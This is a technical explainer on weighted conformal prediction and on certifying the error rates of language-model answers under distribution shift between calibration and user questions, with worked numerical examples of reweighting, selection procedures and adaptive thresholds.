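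The improvement may not come mainly from accurate density ratios. When the calibration questions are all about law and the test questions all about mathematics, the two groups barely overlap, and the true ratio is enormous or infinite for most test questions. Lin and colleagues' domain classifier, made of 50 shallow decision trees, still returned moderate odds. Uneven weights also make the largest weight bigger relative to the total, which raises the threshold. When Lin and colleagues reduced or removed this largest-weight term, coverage could fall below the target on pairs with a large shift. When they multiplied it by up to five, the prediction sets grew quickly with little gain in coverage.

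They argue that the method adapts to the shift, because coverage rose most on the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction did worst. A uniformly higher threshold would also produce part of this pattern, since coverage already near 100% has little room to rise.

Their theorem covers the estimated weights, however inaccurate, but its guarantee is weaker. Like the bound of Barber and colleagues, it subtracts a weighted average of total variation distances from the target coverage, and the developer can't compute that average without the test labels. The average can be above zero even when the weights are exactly right. In the two-group example with weights of 1/3 and 3, it would be at least 9 percentage points, while the weighted theorem guarantees no loss of coverage.

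### Why closeness is different from a density ratio

Lin and colleagues' algorithm uses estimated density ratios as weights and applies the same weights to every prompt in a batch, although they describe the weights as reflecting a calibration question's closeness to the test prompt. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), whom they cite, did weight calibration examples by their similarity to the current input, using nearest neighbours.

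Closeness measures how much two questions resemble each other, not how common they are. A question that is equally common among users and in the calibration set has a density ratio of 1, however closely it resembles the test prompt. Closeness weights therefore don't meet the conditions of the weighted theorem, even under pure covariate shift.

Weights based on embedding similarity can still be useful if questions with similar embeddings have similar distributions of nonconformity scores, because calibration questions close to the test prompt are then informative about it. Lin and colleagues prove a bound that assumes the total variation distance between the score distributions at two embeddings is at most L times the distance between the embeddings. Under a further independence assumption, the loss of coverage is then at most 2L times the weighted average distance from the calibration questions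 to the test question. Weighting by closeness makes that average small. But the developer would have to know L, and estimating it reliably would take labels from every region of the embedding space where users ask questions.

### Weights from domain shares

The simplest way to describe a question is by its subject. Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, sort questions into a few known domains and estimate only each domain's share of the test set. They assign a new question to the domain whose average question embedding is most similar to the new question's embedding.

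Some assignments will be wrong, so Zhou and Cheng use calibration questions, whose domains they know, to measure how often each kind of mistake occurs. They then solve a set of linear equations for the true counts. Suppose the sorting puts 90% of group A's questions in A and 20% of group B's questions in A. Among 1,000 user questions, it puts 375 in A. If a is the true number from group A, then

0.9a + 0.2 × (1,000 − a) = 375

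which gives a = 250. Using the raw count of 375 would have produced the mistaken weights of 0.5 and 2.5 from the earlier example. The equations recover the correct weights of 1/3 and 3.

Their formula weights each calibration question by its domain's estimated share of the test set. These weights are proportional to the density ratio only if the calibration set has the same number of questions from each domain, as theirs did. If a calibration set had 750 questions from domain A and 250 from domain B, and the test set were estimated to be 25% A and 75% B, the formula would give each A question a weight of 0.25 and each B question a weight of 0.75. The two domains would then have equal total weight, when B should have three times as much as A. A developer with an uneven calibration set also has to divide each weight by the domain's share of that set.

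Zhou and Cheng fine-tuned three language models on one domain after another and tested them on three question-answering datasets. They computed nonconformity scores from repeatedly sampled answers. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions from five domains. Unweighted coverage was above the target when 3,000 geography questions dominated the test set, because geography was easier for the model, and below the target when 3,000 entertainment questions did. Reweighting brought coverage close to the target in both cases.

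The prediction sets were larger when the questions were harder. In their full method, which also lets the model decline to answer, the average size with reweighting was:

| Coverage target | Mostly geography | Mostly entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.54 | 3.72 |
| 95% | 4.29 | 10.49 |

A prediction set with ten candidate answers is of little use to someone who wants one answer, even if its coverage is correct.

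The estimated domain counts were off by 1% to 11%, and the dominant domain's count by only 1% or 2%. With these errors, if each of the four smaller domains had 350 questions, the sharper version of the weight-error bound would put the loss of coverage at no more than about 1.4 points in the entertainment test and 2.2 in the geography test. The method can be this accurate because it estimates five numbers instead of a function of thousands of inputs.

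Zhou and Cheng's coverage results assume that calibration and test questions within each domain are exchangeable. Under that assumption, the weighted theorem would apply to the true shares, and the weight-error bound accounts for the estimated ones. The assumption held in their experiments because both sets came from the same datasets. It may fail for users, who might ask about more recent films than the calibration set contains. The method would assign a question from an unlisted domain to the nearest listed one.

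### When the mix keeps changing

Most of these methods estimate one shift from one collection of user questions, so their weights go out of date when the mix of questions changes. *CoFact* (2026), which aims to guarantee the factual accuracy of language models' answers, instead estimates density ratios online and reweights the calibration data as the shift develops.

Frequent updates leave less data for each estimate. If the developer in the two-group example used only the latest 200 questions, and could identify each question's group, the estimate of group B's share would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Using the latest 2,000 would reduce this to about 1 point, but the estimate would take longer to reflect a change. Weights based on the full activation would be much harder to estimate, since 200 new questions are far too few to fit a domain classifier in 4,096 dimensions.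 Updated weights are still estimates, so the theorem for known weights does not cover them.

### The missing test on truth probes

None of the experiments described here applied weighted conformal prediction to a truth or correctness probe on a language model's activations. Laghuvarapu and colleagues used a hidden layer of a network that processed molecules, and Joshi and colleagues, in the cell experiment, used a hidden layer of one that processed images. Lin and colleagues and Zhou and Cheng tested language models, but they computed nonconformity scores from answer probabilities and repeated sampling, and weights from embeddings of the questions.

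A probe could use the last two methods with little change. The developer would compute nonconformity scores from the probe as before, and estimate the weights from sentence embeddings or domain shares. Whether this restores coverage depends on how well the embeddings or domain shares capture what makes users' questions harder. Two questions about medicine may have similar embeddings even though the model answers only one correctly. If users ask more of the questions that the model gets wrong, the embeddings and domain shares may not reflect the change.

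The published set sizes are also a poor guide to how often a probe system would accept an answer. With only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and no empty sets, an average size of 1.3 means that 70% of prediction sets contain a single label. The system would accept 70% of answers if all of these sets were {correct}, but only 35% if half were {incorrect}.

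## What can be certified about accepted answers under shift

In the two-group example, weighting restored coverage on users' questions to about 90%, but this does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. At the new threshold, the prediction sets miss the true label for 9.7% of users' questions. If the system accepts a quarter of users' questions and every miss is an accepted wrong answer, 39% of the accepted answers are wrong.

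A developer can also apply the weights directly to the accepted answers. Suppose that, with a better probe, the threshold accepts 300 calibration answers from group A, 6 of them wrong, and 60 from group B, 9 of them wrong. The unweighted error rate is 15/360, or 4.2%. With the weights of 1/3 and 3 it is

(6 × 1/3 + 9 × 3) / (300 × 1/3 + 60 × 3) = 29/280 = 10.4%

This is only an estimate, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to allow for chance. Some methods provide a guarantee for a batch of questions, and others provide one for a fixed threshold that the system will apply to all later questions.

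### Weighted conformal selection for a batch

Conformal selection, which accepts answers from a batch while bounding the false discovery rate, has a weighted version for covariate shift. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the count of wrong calibration answers with their total weight. For right-or-wrong labels, and leaving ties aside, the p-value of a new answer is

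p = (weight of wrong calibration answers that score higher + weight of the new question) / (weight of the whole calibration set + weight of the new question)

Suppose 12 wrong answers from group A and 10 from group B score higher than a new answer from group B. With weights of 1/3 for group A and 3 for group B, the new answer's p-value is (4 + 30 + 3)/1,003, or 0.037. Without weights it would be 23/1,001, or 0.023, which overstates the evidence that the answer is right. With the correct weights, the chance that a user's question gets a wrong answer with a p-value of t or less is at most t.

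This bounds the risk for one question. For a batch, the standard next step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the sorted p-values with a rising series of cutoffs. The usual proof that it controls the false discovery rate requires a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that when one p-value is small, the others tend to be small too. Unweighted conformal p-values have this property because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains few high-scoring wrong answers, every p-value in the batch falls.

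With weights, replacing a low-scoring calibration answer with a higher-scoring wrong one can lower a new answer's p-value. Suppose 100 calibration questions and two new answers each have a weight of 1. Five wrong calibration answers score above the first new answer and eight score above the second, so the p-values are 6/101 (0.059) and 9/101 (0.089). If a low-scoring calibration answer is replaced with a wrong answer that has a weight of 20 and scores between the two new ones, the total weight rises from 101 to 120. The first p-value falls to 6/120 (0.050), and the second rises to 29/120 (0.242) because the heavy answer outscores it. Without weights, the same replacement would leave the first p-value unchanged.

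Jin and Candès therefore propose a different procedure, weighted conformalized selection. For a batch of m answers and a target q, it works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted p-value of each answer j.
2. Recompute the p-values of all the other answers, treating answer j as a wrong answer in the calibration set.
3. Run Benjamini–Hochberg on the recomputed p-values, with the p-value of answer j set to zero. Call the number of accepted answers r_j.
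4. Make answer j a candidate if its own p-value is at most q × r_j/m.
5. Prune the candidates so that the number accepted is consistent with their values of r_j.

The false discovery rate is then at most q for any sample size, if the examples are independent and the weights are exact. The proof relies on step 2. If answer j is wrong, the recomputed p-values depend on the pooled set of calibration answers and answer j, but not on which member of that set is the new one. Given the pooled set, they therefore carry no further information about the p-value of answer j.

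The pruning can remove every candidate. The deterministic version finds the largest r for which at least r candidates have r_j ≤ r, and keeps those candidates. If there are 50 candidates and each has r_j = 51, no positive r works, so it keeps none. A randomized version first multiplies every r_j by the same random number between 0 and 1, and here it keeps all 50 with probability 50/51. Jin and Candès found that the deterministic version usually selected too few items in their experiments.

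If the weights are estimated from separate data, the bound on the false discovery rate grows from the target q to roughly q × γ², where γ is the largest factor by which any weight is too high or too low. In the earlier example, the developer used weights of 0.5 and 2.5 instead of 1/3 and 3. Rescaling all the weights doesn't affect the selection, and the best rescaling gives a γ² of 1.8. With a 10% target, the false discovery rate is then only guaranteed to stay below roughly 18%. A single badly estimated weight can make this bound useless, even if the weight applies to a very rare kind of question.

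Qin and colleagues also extend their selection method to covariate shift, but their control of the false discovery rate is still asymptotic.

### Using Benjamini–Hochberg anyway

Benjamini–Hochberg can still control the false discovery rate when positive dependence is lost. Jin and Candès proved that it does so in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the weights are bounded. In all their experiments, the false discovery rate also stayed within the target, apart from random variation. In one, they selected molecules likely to bind to an HIV protein from a dataset of 41,127 molecules, after deliberately biasing the calibration set towards those that looked promising.

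*Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) settled the finite-sample question with two counterexamples, which a computer verified in exact arithmetic. The more realistic one has 80 calibration examples and a batch of eight, and its false discovery rate is 11.4% against a target of 10%. Its weights are very uneven for such a small calibration set, since the heaviest is 137 times the lightest.

The largest excesses occur when several right answers share a p-value close to one of the cutoffs. If the calibration set happens to contain too few heavy questions, the p-values of wrong answers are too low, and the same shortage pushes the tied right answers below the cutoff. Benjamini–Hochberg then accepts these right answers and moves to a looser cutoff, which lets in more wrong answers just when their p-values are too low.

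Lim proves that the relative excess over the target is at most of order

√(B × m / (n × q))

where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, m is the batch size and n is the number of calibration examples, with B no larger than n. In a simplified model of large calibration sets, some constructions reach this order. A developer can lower the level at which they run the procedure to allow for the excess, but the proved correction demands a great deal of data. In the two-group example B is 9. To prove that the false discovery rate is at most 13% when running at 10% on a batch of 100, the developer would need about 340,000 calibration questions.

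Lim also searched numerically for bad cases and found that, when B was at most a tenth of n, the relative excess never exceeded 0.17 times the square root. With 1,000 calibration questions and a batch of 100, this rule of thumb gives a false discovery rate of at most about 15% in the two-group example. The worst cases found for batches of that size reached about 12%, but neither figure is a guarantee. Weighted conformalized selection gives exact control with the same weights, so the main reasons to prefer Benjamini–Hochberg are that it is simpler and keeps answers that pruning might discard.

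### Requiring a minimum acceptance rate

A system can meet any limit on errors by accepting almost nothing, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require it to accept answers to at least a share β of users' questions. At most a share α of those accepted answers may be wrong. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with high probability or issues no certificate.

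The error bound and the bound on the acceptance rate need different data. The developer knows whether an accepted answer is wrong only for the labelled calibration questions, so the error bound relies on these questions, reweighted to match the users' mix. Whether the system accepts an answer depends only on its score, which the developer can compute for any user question without checking the answer. The bound on the acceptance rate can therefore use unlabelled user questions, without weights. If 2,400 of 4,000 randomly chosen user questions score above a fixed threshold, the developer can be 95% confident that the acceptance rate is at least 58.7%.

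For the error bound, Liu and colleagues multiply the loss used in *LEC* (1 − α for an accepted wrong answer, −α for an accepted right one) by each question's weight and test whether the average is at most zero. In the example at the start of this section, with α = 0.1, the weighted losses add up to 29 − 0.1 × 280 = 1, which is above zero, so the threshold fails. A threshold passes only if the average is far enough below zero to allow for chance and, if the weights are estimated, for errors in the weights.

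The amount of data required depends mainly on the slack s, the difference between the highest acceptance rate compatible with the error target and the rate that the developer demands. With exact weights, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are

labelled questions: β / (κs)²

unlabelled questions: β / s²

where κ is how far the chance of error among borderline answers exceeds α. If the system could accept 60% of questions at the target error rate, a developer who demands 55% instead of 50% halves the slack and needs about four times as much data of both kinds. If κ is 0.2, the formula for labelled questions gives 25 times as many as the formula for unlabelled ones.

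### Why a limit on the weights is not enough

Suppose the developer doesn't know the weights, only that none exceeds some limit, such as 2. Liu and colleagues prove that this is not generally enough information for certification, however much data the developer collects. They set a target of 50% for both the accepted error rate and the acceptance rate. No procedure that wrongly certifies at most one time in eight can have a better than even chance of certifying in every case where the targets are attainable. This holds even if the system could accept 75% of questions at the target error rate.

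The argument uses pairs of similar kinds of question. In each pair, the model might be wrong on 60% of one kind and 40% of the other. If users ask the harder kind 1.5 times as often as it appears in calibration, and the easier kind half as often, the error rate for the pair is 55%. If the frequencies are reversed, it is 45%. The developer can use the labelled calibration questions to estimate which kind is harder and the unlabelled user questions to estimate which kind users ask more often, but combining the two requires questions from the same pair in both samples. If there are vastly more pairs than questions, this almost never happens, and the two cases produce practically the same data. A procedure that certified the answers when the error rate was 45% would therefore also certify them when it was 55%.

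Collecting more questions doesn't remove the problem, because there could always be more pairs. The problem arises even with good overlap, since every kind of question here is between half and 1.5 times as common among users as in calibration. The developer therefore has to assume that the weights follow a simpler pattern. In Liu and colleagues' practical version, the developer divides the questions into a fixed number of groups in advance and assumes that the weight is constant within each group, as in the two-group example.

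### Certificates in simulation and a refusal on news questions

Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 settings, varying the strength of the shift and other conditions, and ran each at least 1,000 times. In the table, a violation means a method certified a threshold at which the error exceeded its limit or the acceptance rate fell below its minimum.

| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings with significant violations |
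|---|---|---|
| Certificate with exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Plain weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

The certificates with exact or estimated weights had no violations. Plain weighted conformal prediction had significant violations in every setting where it certified anything. These violations don't contradict its theorem, which doesn't cover either of the two rates.

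Certification required many more examples when the weights were estimated. In one setting, the method with exact weights certified every time with 16,384 examples, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Some of this difference comes from other details of the two procedures. The number of examples needed also rises with the number of groups. With about a million examples, the method with estimated weights certified every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16.

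Across 640 simulated cases, the ordinary effective sample size had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the required sample size. A similar measure restricted to accepted questions had a correlation of 0.94. Questions with large weights matter much less to the bound on accepted errors if the system abstains on them.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and tested on NewsQA (questions about news articles). They wanted at most 10% errors among accepted answers and an acceptance rate of at least 60%, with 95% confidence. For both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method issued no certificate in any of 1,000 runs.

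They then estimated from the NewsQA labels that, at a 10% error rate, the system could have accepted only about 5% of questions with Llama and 21% with DeepSeek. Even at a 20% error rate, it could have accepted only 52.5% with DeepSeek. The refusals were therefore probably right, and more calibration data would not have helped. With Llama, taking the estimates at face value certified a threshold in 99.9% of runs, but on average 27.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

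A test on one pair of datasets where the targets are unattainable can show that the method avoids a false certificate there, but not that the method is useful, because a procedure that always refused to certify would have done equally well. It also doesn't test whether the weights are constant within groups, since the method never relied on that assumption to certify anything. A more informative test would use a pair of datasets where the targets are attainable, and count how often the method certifies a threshold and how often it is wrong.

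### Marking a sample of accepted answers

A developer who can get marked answers from the new domain doesn't need the weights to check a threshold. They fix the threshold, let the system run on users' questions, choose accepted answers at random and mark them. If the true accepted error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no error among 59 answers would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

If 5% of accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048. This is below 0.05, so 59 answers with no errors support an error rate below 5% among accepted answers at 95% confidence. A sample of 58 would not be enough, because the chance would be 0.051. For a limit of 1%, the developer would need 299 answers with no errors.

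The check works under covariate shift, conditional shift or both, because the marked answers are drawn from the accepted answers in deployment. It also bounds the error rate among accepted answers without dividing by the acceptance rate.

The price is the marking, and 59 answers are enough only if all of them are right. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 59 has no error only 30% of the time, so a good threshold would usually fail. The developer can plan a larger sample that allows some errors:

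| Errors allowed | Answers to mark for a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

If the test uses 181 accepted answers and allows up to four errors, a threshold with a true error rate of 2% passes about 70% of the time. The developer must choose the sample size beforehand, because marking more answers until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. Trying several thresholds also requires a correction. With a Bonferroni correction for five thresholds, each would need 90 accepted answers with no errors instead of 59.

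The developer must also sample answers at random, rather than use the ones that users complain about. The sampled answers must be reasonably independent, which ten versions of one question would not be. The result applies only to the period in which the developer took the sample, so it doesn't cover later changes in the questions or the facts.

### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

If true labels keep arriving, the developer can adjust the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value α_t that changes after each question:

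α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set for question t missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size (not the weight error above). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next threshold stricter. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

In the two-group example, the shift raises the miss rate at the old threshold to 22%. At first α_t falls by an average of 0.0006 per question. It has to reach about 0.043 to bring the miss rate back to 10%, which takes a few hundred questions. The developer doesn't need to know whether the cause was covariate or conditional shift.

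The guarantee concerns the average number of misses over time and holds for any sequence of questions, because α_t cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, the set contains both labels, and there can be no miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T questions gives

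|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions. The bound is this large because it also covers miss rates below the target. For miss rates above the target, the same argument gives a bound of (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 21/T, so the average miss rate over 1,000 questions is at most 12.1%.

A larger step size lets the threshold adapt faster but makes it less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict stock price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below the 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to it.

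This method needs a steady supply of labels. If the original calibration scores stay in use, the developer can skip grading answers whose prediction set contains both labels, because those sets always include the true label. But the developer still has to grade the answers that the system accepts and those that it labels "incorrect", including answers that users never saw, so feedback on accepted answers alone is not enough for the update.

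The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary coverage, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* points out, because it is an average over the whole stream. A run of misses this week can be balanced by unusually few next week. The guarantee still counts misses among all questions, so it doesn't directly bound the error rate among accepted answers.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

Without labels from the new domain, a developer can assume a limit on how much the distribution of nonconformity scores changes and prepare for the worst shift within it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do this for several ways of measuring the change. One of these leads to a simple formula. Let D be the average of (r − 1)² over the calibration population, where r is the density ratio of the true labels' nonconformity scores. If a threshold covers a share b of calibration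 questions, its coverage after the shift is at least

b − √(D × b × (1 − b))

The developer chooses b so that this lower bound equals the target. The limit applies to the scores of the true labels, so the method handles conditional shift as well as covariate shift. The impossibility result for unknown weights doesn't apply, because the method guarantees only coverage, not a minimum acceptance rate.

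Guaranteeing coverage from a limit on D alone requires a much stricter threshold. In the two-group example, the weights of 1/3 and 3 give a D of at most 1.33. A developer who knew only that limit would have to cover 99.3% of the calibration questions to guarantee 90% coverage for users. Out of 1,000 calibration questions, the prediction sets could miss the true label on about six, compared with 43 if the developer knew the exact weights and about 100 if there were no shift. With the stricter threshold, the sets would contain both labels far more often, and the system would accept fewer answers.

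The developer also can't check D without labels from users' questions. Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate a plausible amount of shift, but call this part of their method heuristic. If the actual shift exceeds the limit, coverage can fall below the target.

Even when the limit is right, the method bounds only the rate of misses among all questions. To bound the rate among accepted answers, the developer has to divide by the acceptance rate, which the stricter threshold lowers. Liu and colleagues simulated a different worst-case method, which certified none of the 1,024 settings.
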